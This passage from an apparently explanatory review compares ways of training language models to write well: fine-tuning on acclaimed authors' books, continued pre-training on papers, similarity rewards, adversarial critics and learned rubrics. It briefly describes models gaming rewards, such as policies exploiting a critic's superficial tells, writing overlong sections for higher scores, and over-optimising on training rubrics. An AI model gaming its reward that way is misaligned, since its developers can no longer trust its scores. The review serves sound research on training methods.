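Here $V$ is quality and $\text{Sim}$ is similarity, both between 0 and 1. In a hypothetical example, a supervised model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4, while a preference-trained model's have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6. The supervised model scores higher on variety alone (0.6 to 0.4), but the preference-trained model scores higher when quality is included (0.26 to 0.15).

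Shypula and colleagues found this reversal in practice. On 100 story prompts, preference-trained models were less varied than supervised ones by the plain measure but more varied by the combined one. The same AI judge supplied the quality and similarity scores, so its biases could affect both. In programming, where running the code shows whether it works, preference-trained models produced more duplicates among their working programs but still scored higher on the combined measure because more of their programs worked. A strong model that already writes good text nearly every time has less room to improve in quality, so losing variety is more likely to lower its combined score.

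## Fine-tuning on the work of skilled authors

The strongest evidence that imitation can improve a capable model comes from literary prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 chat model, on the complete works of one acclaimed author at a time. Expert readers usually preferred the human writing when models were only prompted, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI writing more often than not.

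### Fifty authors and their imitators

Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose 50 authors with distinctive styles, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of these writers each wrote an imitation of 200 to 450 words, for $75 a passage. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, from which they wrote a new version. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and each wrote one passage per author. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage.

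GPT-4o was the only one of the three that outsiders could fine-tune at the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon made 30 versions of it, one for each of 30 living authors. They bought the authors' e-books and built the training pairs backwards:

1. They split each book into excerpts of 250 to 650 words that made sense on their own.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt, who appears in it and whether the narration is in the first or third person.
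3. This description became the prompt, together with a request for a certain number of words in the author's style. The author's own excerpt became the response to imitate.

A machine therefore wrote the requests, but the model learned to produce only the author's text. The training data excluded the passage that the model would later have to write afresh. Each version then wrote one passage, which was compared with all three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

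The 28 writers judged the pairs without knowing which passage was which, and never judged their own work. So did 131 lay readers, all college-educated people from Britain and the United States. Three experts and five lay readers voted on each pair. One question was which passage was better written. The other was which came closer to the author's style, and for this one the readers also saw the original passage. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage:

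| Readers and question | Three prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts, style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers, style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Experts thus preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the models had only a prompt. The first column averages three models, so it understates how much GPT-4o improved in the experts' judgement. Before fine-tuning, they preferred GPT-4o's passage on quality in just 12 per cent of its pairs.

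The 62 per cent is less certain than the 90 pairs suggest, because they contain only 30 different AI passages. If all 90 pairs were independent, the Wilson interval would be 52 to 72 per cent. With only 30 independent comparisons, it would be 44 to 77 per cent, which includes an even split. For style, the interval based on 30 comparisons is 64 to 91 per cent. The fine-tuned models therefore very probably imitated the authors' styles better than the human writers did, but their lead in quality among experts is less certain. Fine-tuning almost certainly improved GPT-4o by the experts' standards, since even 44 per cent is far above 12 per cent.

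### Why expert and lay readers disagreed

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a companion study with the same 28 writers, 50 authors and design, so it can't count as independent confirmation. It replaces the 131 lay readers with 516, counts each reader's verdict separately instead of taking a majority, and reports GPT-4o's results before and after fine-tuning. On quality, GPT-4o's share of the experts' verdicts rose from 19 to 58 per cent after fine-tuning. Its share of the lay readers' verdicts was already 62 per cent and rose only to 70.

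Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than these percentages. They divide the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. When readers must choose one of two passages, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so a win rate of $p$ gives

$$\text{odds ratio}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The experts' odds ratio of 8.16 for style therefore corresponds to a win rate of 74 per cent, and their odds ratio of 1.87 for quality corresponds to 58 per cent.

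The readers' written explanations suggest why the two groups differed. Lay readers tended to prefer passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although he is famous for writing them. Experts paid more attention to the narrator's voice, to specific images and to whether a passage explained too much. All three experts preferred a human-written passage to the imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte that GPT-4o wrote from a prompt, and two of them objected to its comparison of the passing weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three preferred the fine-tuned version to the same human passage, mostly for its stronger narrative voice.

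Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that experts agreed with one another far more (a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67) than lay readers did (0.07 to 0.22). But in interviews after the experiment, one of the expert writers admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having overlooked the more unusual text. Several others said they had lost confidence in their ability to recognise AI writing.

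A developer who had only lay readers judge quality would have seen little reason to fine-tune GPT-4o on literature, and might have concluded that the model already wrote better than trained writers.

### Detectability, corpus size and cost

Fine-tuning also removed the features by which software recognises AI text. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages, one of the 30 fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those with high detection scores. The density of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this link, and almost none after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes the stylistic features that put experts off. This is plausible, but only one fine-tuned passage was still detectable, which leaves very little data for measuring the link after fine-tuning.

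The researchers blame GPT-4o's post-training for its safe and polite default prose. If they are right, part of the gain came from undoing that training. The novels may have taught the model new skills, or they may have restored a stylistic range that the base model already had. Telling these apart would require fine-tuning the base model on the same books or prompting it with the same excerpts, and neither study did so.

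The amount of fine-tuning text seemed to make no difference to how often readers preferred the AI passage. It ranged from 0.9 million tokens for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. This fits LIMA, where more examples of the same kind did not help either. However, each author's result depends on a single AI passage, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

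The results for individual authors also varied widely. With both groups of readers combined, the share of quality verdicts that went to the AI passage ranged from 49 per cent for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93 per cent for Cheryl Strayed. On style, the human imitators clearly won only for Tulathimutte, where the AI passage got 18 per cent of the verdicts. Because lay readers gave seven of every eight verdicts, these figures mostly reflect their taste.

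Fine-tuning a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for the same number of words from the study's writers. The $81 covers raw text in short pieces, but not the work of turning them into a book.

### The limits of the comparison

In these comparisons, the fine-tuned models beat writers who were imitating an author, not the authors themselves. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the original passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. They acknowledge that their writers may not be especially good at imitation. The writers could choose whom to imitate and take as long as they liked, but their instructions contained only 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuning data was on average 583 times as long as the prompt. Beating a graduate student's imitation of Ishiguro doesn't show that a model writes as well as Ishiguro,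 or as well as the student does in their own voice.

The task also left out much of what makes fiction hard, so the results are about sentences and voice. The summary supplied the characters and events, and neither side had to sustain a plot beyond 450 words.

In a supplement, Chakrabarty and colleagues explain that GPT-4o corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in some of the fine-tuned models' passages before anyone judged them. In rare cases they discarded a passage and generated another because it copied the author's words or left out part of the content. They describe no such correction for the human passages, and at least one reached the judges with the misspelling "fanatasizing". Small errors like this could affect which of two good passages readers choose.

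Memorization may also explain part of the success. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can lead models, including GPT-4o, to reproduce text from copyrighted books word for word. In the passages that readers judged, though, phrases from the author's books made up at most about 10 per cent of the words in any passage, and five passages contained none. But the original passages came from published books, so GPT-4o may have seen them in pre-training even though the fine-tuning data left them out.

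The studies compare fine-tuning with prompting. They don't include a model trained on rewards for this task, which is their most important limitation for choosing between the two training methods. A fair comparison would have used another copy of GPT-4o, rewarded for passages that a good judge found close to the author's work. The judge could have used the same books as the standard.

### One author or many annotators

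These results are consistent with the warning that copying the average of mixed demonstrations makes a strong model worse, because GPT-4o was not strong at this task by the experts' standards. With prompting alone, it lost 88 per cent of its comparisons with graduate students' imitations, and the authors they were imitating presumably write better still. The average example was therefore well above the model's own level, and moving towards it was an improvement. By the lay readers' standards, GPT-4o was already ahead of the students, so it had less to gain from the same books, and fine-tuning improved its results much less.

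The examples were also far less noisy than a typical set of annotators' answers. Authors revise a novel many times, and editors and publishers reject most of what they receive. Annotators usually have much less time, and developers may keep most of what annotators submit. Fine-tuning reinforces unlikely words the most, and these words are often what makes a good novel worth reading, whereas many of them in a careless answer are mistakes.

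Each model also had to learn only one author's style. An author's preferences in rhythm, vocabulary and imagery recur on almost every page, so thousands of excerpts push the model in a similar direction. Annotators' habits differ, and the prompt rarely indicates whose to follow. A short round of training on their writing might produce a blend that resembles none of them. In theory, the variety alone wouldn't lower quality, because a perfect imitator of 30 good novelists would write like one of them each time.

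Because the authors were both excellent and consistent, the studies can't show whether quality or consistency mattered more. Fine-tuning one model on all 30 authors, without naming them in the prompts, would test consistency. Fine-tuning a model on the collected work of one mediocre writer would test quality. If the mixture argument is right, a strong model would get worse with this training, however consistent the writer was.

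### Research papers as training text

Broader collections of human text have produced smaller gains. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million research papers, about 30 billion tokens, for continued pre-training, which is further next-token prediction on a chosen collection. They then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 writing examples.

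Their main idea was to reconstruct how someone might have written each paper. A language model read the finished paper and wrote a request for it, an overall plan, and some deliberation before each section. The sections and the abstract kept their original wording. The additions roughly doubled the length, so people wrote about half of the resulting text.

Xu and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on 50 billion tokens each. One copy saw only educational web pages. The others saw 20 billion tokens of web pages and 30 billion of either plain papers or papers with reconstructed plans. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, scored their writing:

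| Training before the writing examples | Average of four writing benchmarks | Academic writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| Web pages | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| Plain papers and web pages | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Papers with plans and web pages | 53.5 to 54.3 | 58.9 to 59.5 |

Training on the plain papers improved academic writing by about 2 points but barely changed the average. The versions with plans did better on both, although they contained only about 15 billion tokens of researchers' prose, half as much as the plain version, so the additional gain must come from the machine-written plans or the way they organise the text. Adding a plausible account of a writer's decisions may help because published prose shows only their results.

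Plans written by a 4-billion-parameter model gave the highest average, slightly ahead of those from a 27-billion-parameter model, so a stronger teacher is unlikely to explain the differences between the versions with plans. However, all the models that wrote plans were newer than the one being trained and may have passed on some of their habits.

In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced half of the 20,000 writing examples with answers that a model had derived from passages in papers. Without continued pre-training, this raised the academic score from 55.4 to 63.7, but lowered the score on a broader writing benchmark from 49.3 to 47.3 and on a test of writing to a set length from 60.8 to 56.5. The academic benchmark probably favours the new examples because its tasks were drawn from papers much as the new examples were. Two other AI judges also rated the versions with plans higher, but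 no human readers took part, and the experiments cover only one small base model.

### Thirteen genres without human answers

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion*, started with prompts and human stories from a Reddit writing forum but did not train their model on the stories. GPT-5 drafted lists of the conventions of 13 genres, such as rhyme schemes for rap and player mechanics for game design, and people revised them. GPT-5-mini then wrote new requests, using a few forum posts as examples each time, and Qwen3-235B wrote all 50,000 responses in the final collection. Fine-tuning on this collection therefore trains a model to imitate a stronger AI model, not human authors.

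Fine-tuning on the work of skilled authors worked well for small chat models. On a general writing benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 43.7 to 60.6 and Qwen3 8B's from 56.1 to 63.6, and the gains were also large with two other AI judges. The weaker model improved more, as expected when both learn from the same teacher. Output also became more varied as the number of genres in the training data increased, rising from 3.87 to 4.81 on a measure of how many distinct answers a model gives.

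Chang and colleagues also compared their collection with two existing sets of writing examples by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 2,000 examples from each. Human raters scored the resulting models' responses to 50 prompts. The model trained on the new collection received 59.3 points, against 57.7 and 56.9 for the others. With so few prompts, differences this small could be due to chance. None of the comparisons includes a model fine-tuned on the original Reddit stories, which would have shown whether the machine-written responses were better to learn from than the human stories that inspired them.

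## Human text as the standard for a reward

Developers can train a model on human text without making it copy the words. The model writes its own response to the prompt the human answered, and the reward depends on how close that response is to the human one, or on whether a judge rates it as highly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts training methods by whether they learn from verifiers, preferences or demonstrations. Like SFT, these reward methods learn from demonstrations, but they train the model on its own text, as reinforcement learning does.

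### Rewarding similarity

The simplest version turns an ordinary fine-tuning dataset into a source of rewards. In the method of Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, a base model writes eight responses to each prompt, and each response earns a reward for being similar in meaning to the one in the dataset. An embedding model, which represents a text as a long list of numbers, makes the comparison:

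$$r(x,y,y^*)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\;\|E(y^*)\|}$$

Here $y^*$ is the response in the dataset and $E(y)$ is the list of numbers for text $y$. This quantity, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A good paraphrase can score nearly as high as an exact copy, whereas SFT gives no credit for a paraphrase.

Mixed demonstrations have a different effect under this reward than under SFT. Suppose half the writers give a careful reply and half a careless one, and the similarity between the two kinds is 0.5. Either kind of reply then scores 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75. A reply whose embedding lies exactly between them has a similarity of 0.87 to both, so it scores highest. SFT would reproduce the mixture, while the similarity reward favours a compromise every time. Errors that differ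 between writers partly cancel in the compromise, but errors they share remain.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three base models and two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY, with 100,000 examples from each. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The figures include a correction for length, and the rewards came from the larger of two embedding models:

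| Base model and dataset | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TULU | 4.1% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 7B, TULU | 8.3% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 32B, TULU | 14.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | 14.9% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | 21.0% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | 37.1% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

RLSR beat SFT on the same data in five of the six cases, and using both was always best. RLSR also did less damage to other abilities. On TULU, SFT lowered Qwen 7B's school maths score from 81.5 to 73.5 per cent, while RLSR raised it to 84.4. But SFT used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher, which may explain part of the difference.

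Wang and colleagues call the responses in both datasets human-labelled, but general instruction collections often contain many AI-written responses, so their work is weak evidence about human prose. The reward is also a poor fit for literary writing, because embeddings probably capture a text's subject better than its quality. A flat retelling of a good story might earn almost as much as the story itself, and a better story with a different plot would earn less.

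### A critic that looks for the human text

Developers can also train a model to make the comparison. In adversarial training, a critic learns to tell human text from the policy's text, and the policy receives a reward when the critic classifies its text as human. The critic then trains on the policy's new texts, and the cycle repeats.

The theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make an expert's behaviour close to optimal. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the update for language models. Let $r_\phi$ be a reward with adjustable parameters $\phi$. The ideal policy $\pi_\phi$ is again the reference model reweighted by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, so the log-probability of a human response $y^*$ is

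$$\log\pi_\phi(y^*\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid x)+\frac{r_\phi(x,y^*)}{\beta}-\log Z_\phi(x)$$

The first term does not depend on $\phi$, and the gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is the average gradient of $r_\phi/\beta$ over the policy's own responses. Averaging over the human responses gives

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\phi(y^*\mid x)]=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y^*\sim\text{humans}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y^*)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)]\Big)$$

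Each update raises the reward for human texts and lowers it for texts the policy generates. Learning stops when the reward can no longer distinguish between the two.

The quantity on the left is the same log-likelihood that SFT maximises. With a reward that could represent any function and with unlimited training, the policy would therefore copy the human mixture exactly, just as in SFT. This would harm a strong model. In an invented example, people write careful replies half the time and the model does so 90 per cent of the time. A perfect critic that sees equal numbers of human and model replies will assign a careful reply a probability of $0.5/(0.5+0.9)$, or 36 per cent, of being human, and a careless reply a probability of $0.5/(0.5+0.1)$, or 83 per cent. The model gets a higher reward for careless replies because humans write them more often than it does.

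In practice, critics tend to learn whichever differences between human and model text are easiest to spot. If every human poem in a dataset had a stray line break left over from its source website, a critic could identify the human poems by that alone, and the policy would learn to add line breaks.

SPIN trains a model through a similar game, but without a separate critic. In each round, the model learns to favour the human response over one that its previous version wrote. Swamy and colleagues proved that a simple variant of this adds nothing to SFT on average. Cai and colleagues used a similar method, three rounds of DPO after SFT, as a baseline and got erratic results. GPT-5 scored the poems of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 53.7 out of 100 after SFT, then at 48.6, 10.3 and 29.3 after the three rounds. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 57.4 after SFT to 69.8 after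 the third round.

Other methods have had trouble with longer texts. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous developer, describes trying two of them. TextGAIL, an adversarial method, beat SFT when responses were limited to 64 tokens, but training became unstable at 1,024. The second, an inverse reinforcement learning method from Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), raised a small model's win rate against human texts from 4.5 to 12.5 per cent at one fixed temperature, according to an AI judge. But no single setting matched the best results that SFT achieved across all its settings.

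### Competing with human poems

The method that Cai and colleagues propose, RARO, is more stable because the critic sees a human response and a model response to the same prompt side by side. It names the one it thinks is human or declares a tie. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{critic}}=\mathbf{1}[\text{picks the human text}]+\tau_c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{tie}]$$

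$$R_{\text{policy}}=\mathbf{1}[\text{picks the model's text}]+\tau_p\,\mathbf{1}[\text{tie}]$$

For maths, Cai and colleagues set $\tau_c$ to 0.55, so the critic does best to declare a tie when its chance of picking correctly is below 55 per cent. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy would receive a random reward.

One language model serves as both policy and critic. Half of the critic's training pairs come from earlier versions of the policy, because otherwise the policy returns to old exploits that the critic can no longer detect. In a maths run without these older pairs, the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, and accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent.

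For the poetry experiment, Cai and colleagues took an existing collection of about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the results, scoring each new poem and comparing it with the human original. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Training | Maths accuracy | Poetry score | Poems preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
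| SFT | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| RARO | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Rewards from an answer checker | 66.2% | – | – |

Training the model to compete with human poems (RARO) worked much better than training it to copy the same poems (SFT). The comparison is not perfectly even, since the RARO model could plan at length before writing and the SFT model could not. However, adding plans to the SFT data lowered the poetry score to 57.7, possibly because the model's own plans were weak. The model was also far from strong at poetry, and no human readers judged its poems. GPT-5 almost never preferred them to the human poems at first, and after RARO it still chose the human poem three times out of four.

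The critic seems to have learned less about poetry than about maths. Cai and colleagues used the trained critic to choose the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in maths from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent, but in poetry the score rose by only 2 points and the win rate stayed at 25 per cent. The rewards of both the policy and the critic also fluctuated during training on poetry, although the poems improved overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to image generation, where a powerful critic can focus too much on temporary flaws. They add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, which makes it hard to say what standard it applies.

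### Matching the statistics of human writing

Rosmine starts from the observation that SFT fails even at its own goal of reproducing the human distribution. Distribution Fine Tuning, the method in the blog post, aims to make a model's texts as a whole resemble the human ones. (It shares its initials with Dynamic Fine-Tuning but is unrelated.) One of the measures Rosmine uses is the maximum mean discrepancy:

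$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are human texts, $y$ and $y'$ are the model's, and $k$ is high for texts with similar embeddings. The discrepancy is zero only if the distributions of human and model texts are the same. If a model's texts are generic, they resemble one another more than they resemble human texts, and the discrepancy rises.

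Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web texts. The SFT versions could avoid either repetition or nonsense, depending on the temperature, but not both:

| Source of the texts | Three sentences in a row start with the same word | Contains non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 17% | 0.1% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 53% | 1% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 16% | 36% |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 19% | 8% |

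Distribution Fine Tuning roughly halved the discrepancy for the 14-billion-parameter model, from 0.037 to 0.018. An AI judge preferred its texts to the human originals 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent for the best SFT result Rosmine got in any setting. In a second test, the figure for Distribution Fine Tuning was 37 per cent. SFT did not improve further when it was trained on all the texts instead of half. But the algorithm is a trade secret, so nobody else can check the results or tell whether the method uses a reward.

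In the same kind of test, the judge preferred GPT-5.4's writing to the human originals 98 per cent of the time, even though the model had no training on these texts. By that standard, a leading model would get worse if it wrote more like people do. GPT-5.4's prose may be better than that of the average web page, or AI judges may overrate AI prose. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use human text as a standard.

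### Teaching a judge to prefer expert writing

Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, think the judges are at fault, at least when the human writers are experts. They took well-written scientific papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write the missing part at about the original length. The same two models compared the new sections with the originals, reading each pair in both orders. They preferred the AI version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used rubrics that a model had written from a standard prompt, the AI version scored higher every time.

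A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write even less like the experts. But Li and colleagues only assume that the experts' sections are better. They didn't have people compare those sections with the AI versions.

Their remedy is RL-XAR, short for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It learns what to look for from existing human texts, without new ratings from people:

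1. A language model reads a set of instructions and a paper with one section missing, then writes four to six weighted criteria for that section.
2. A judge scores the human section and an AI-written one from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The total is the weighted average, with a penalty for missing the target length.
3. Another model sees the scores and the judge's brief reasons, starting with the papers where the human section did worst. It rewrites the instructions to widen the human lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
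4. After several rounds, the developers keep the instructions that worked best.

The length penalty is necessary because models without a limit wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it.

Li and colleagues first tried this with sections from eight papers and checked the results on five others. There, the AI sections initially led by 4.2 points, but at the peak the human sections led by 2.8. Most of the reversal came from the AI sections' marks, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human sections' marks rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

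The first rubrics were checklists of the paper's content, so they favoured a section that summarised the whole paper. The learned rubrics give higher scores to sections that leave out what belongs elsewhere. Their heaviest criterion, worth 35 to 40 per cent of the total, is whether the section keeps to its own purpose. That is sensible, but some rules are stricter than good practice. One forbids any mention of the authors' own method in the related-work section, where many good papers explain how their approach differs from earlier ones. Despite the instruction to ignore superficial signs, some rules may only describe habits that separate these particular authors from current models.

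### Training on the learned rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round, they learned new rubrics that targeted the trained model's remaining faults, and trained it on both sets. They kept a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, on a scale where the human sections get 10:

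| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round is a clear case of over-optimisation. The model's score rose above the human level on the rubrics it trained on, fell by a third on the second set and didn't change on the third. The second round brought a real gain on the unseen rubrics. Li and colleagues rank the writers by their lowest score across the three sets, which puts the trained model ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 by 9.6 to 9.4. The two are level on the only set the model had never trained on, which is still impressive for a 27-billion-parameter model.

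For stories, the model read about 2,500 words of a public-domain novel and wrote the next 300. The rubrics came from lesser-read books by winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. For Wikipedia, the model received an article's title and a section heading, and the standard was the text of articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly. In both cases, Li and colleagues dropped passages that a model could recite from memory, and they ran only one round of training:

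| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections, lowest of three scores | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The story score probably overstates the improvement because it comes from the rubrics used in training. In the first round on papers, such a gain carried over only weakly to other rubrics. Li and colleagues attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the judge used in training. Missing knowledge is another likely cause, because the model had to supply the facts from memory, and training on a reward can't teach it facts it never produces.

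The judge's ability matters. With the learned rubrics, stronger judges preferred the human-written stories and Wikipedia sections, but Qwen3.5-27B still rated the AI-written ones higher, so it could not have trained itself this way. Rubrics learned with one strong judge also worked with another, so they don't just exploit one judge's quirks.

### The blind comparisons

Li and colleagues also judged some of the texts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. For sections written for their own papers, where they are the experts, they preferred the RL-XAR model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For stories, they preferred it by 19 to 1. If the comparisons were independent, the Wilson intervals are 67 to 97 per cent for the papers and 76 to 99 per cent for the stories.

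These margins are too large to be due to chance, and they support the improvement that the rubrics measured. But the readers had designed the method and knew what the rubrics penalize. The untrained model tended to cram a miniature paper into each section, and its stories relied on poor similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth". A reader who has spent months trying to remove such habits will notice them even in a blind test. The blind tests also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, not with the human originals or a leading model.

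In their main experiments and appendix, Li and colleagues do not test a copy of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on the same human sections. Their results therefore show that expert text can supply a useful reward, but not that this works better than imitating the text. A fine-tuned copy might also have learned to stay on topic and avoid bad similes, since the human authors do both. The closest available comparison is Cai and colleagues' experiment with poems, in which training on the reward worked clearly better than imitation, but with a much weaker model and only an AI judge.

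### Sentences that grew too long

After training on the story rubrics, the model's sentences were twice as long as before and well above the human average. It also used too many semicolons and too few paragraph breaks. To correct this, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric reward by a second factor that a short program computes:

$$r=r_{\text{rubric}}\times\frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12}s_f$$

Each $s_f$ compares one feature of the text, such as average sentence length, with that feature in the human continuation of the same story. It is 1 if the two values differ by at most one standard deviation of the feature among human texts, and it declines to a minimum value at four standard deviations.

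| Feature | Human | Before training | Rubric reward only | With the second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in words | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The repair worked for these features, and the rubric score stayed the same. The unchanged score is worrying, because a judge that gives the same mark to stories with such different rhythms misses something readers would probably notice. The program can only correct features that someone has thought to include, and it counts any large departure from the original author's habits as a fault. But the model can vary freely within one standard deviation, which gives it far more room than SFT does.

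### When the human text is not good enough

RL-XAR depends on human writing that is better than the model's. To test this, Li and colleagues applied the learned rubrics to papers of different quality and compared the human sections with GPT-5.6's. The human sections scored higher by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. They take this as evidence that the rubrics measure real quality, and they expect that poor human text would teach a strong model little or nothing. An AI model had rated the writing quality of the papers used to learn the rubrics, so its ratings helped determine which human texts counted as expert.

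The same limit applies to ordinary annotators. If their texts are about as good as the model's, there is no consistent difference in quality for rubrics to capture, and the search may produce rubrics that reward superficial signs. If their texts are worse, any rubric that favours them must reward whatever makes them worse, as the perfect critic did with careless replies. Li and colleagues stop the cycle when they can no longer find rubrics that favour the human writers. A model that already writes better than its annotators should meet that stopping condition from the start, unless someone first selects the annotators' best work.

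## Combining imitation and reward in one training sequence

Most developers combine imitation with rewards because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces. A few demonstrations can make a rare kind of response common enough to reward. People no longer write most of these demonstrations, and researchers disagree about what each stage contributes.

### Why rewards need a starting point

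Suppose a program gives a model a reward of 1 for solving a maths problem and 0 for failing. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in 16 independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This comes to 1.6 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, and to 81 per cent at a success rate of 10 per cent. GRPO compares the answers in a group with one another, so it learns nothing when all 16 fail or all 16 succeed. The useful groups contain both successes and failures:

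| Success rate | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

If demonstrations raise the success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the model still fails nearly every time, but it gets a useful group nine times as often. Without initial training on demonstrations, reinforcement learning often stalls on harder tasks, according to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025).

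*Select and Improve* includes a controlled example with chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's results on chains of three to five problems when the fine-tuning examples had included chains of two. Without any chains in those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the individual problems.

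A base model can also fail simply because it rambles. When Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, every run failed because the program couldn't find an answer to score in the model's output. Too much imitation was also a problem, because reinforcement learning couldn't restore a heavily over-trained fine-tuned model's performance on unfamiliar versions of the task.

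A low score after fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee that rewards will help. Microsoft Community Hub's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, from August 2026, reports a controlled comparison on structured generation, where the output has to follow a fixed format. Headroom, or room for improvement after supervised fine-tuning, was not enough on its own to make GRPO worthwhile. One possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that a model that always fails has the most headroom but gets no useful groups.

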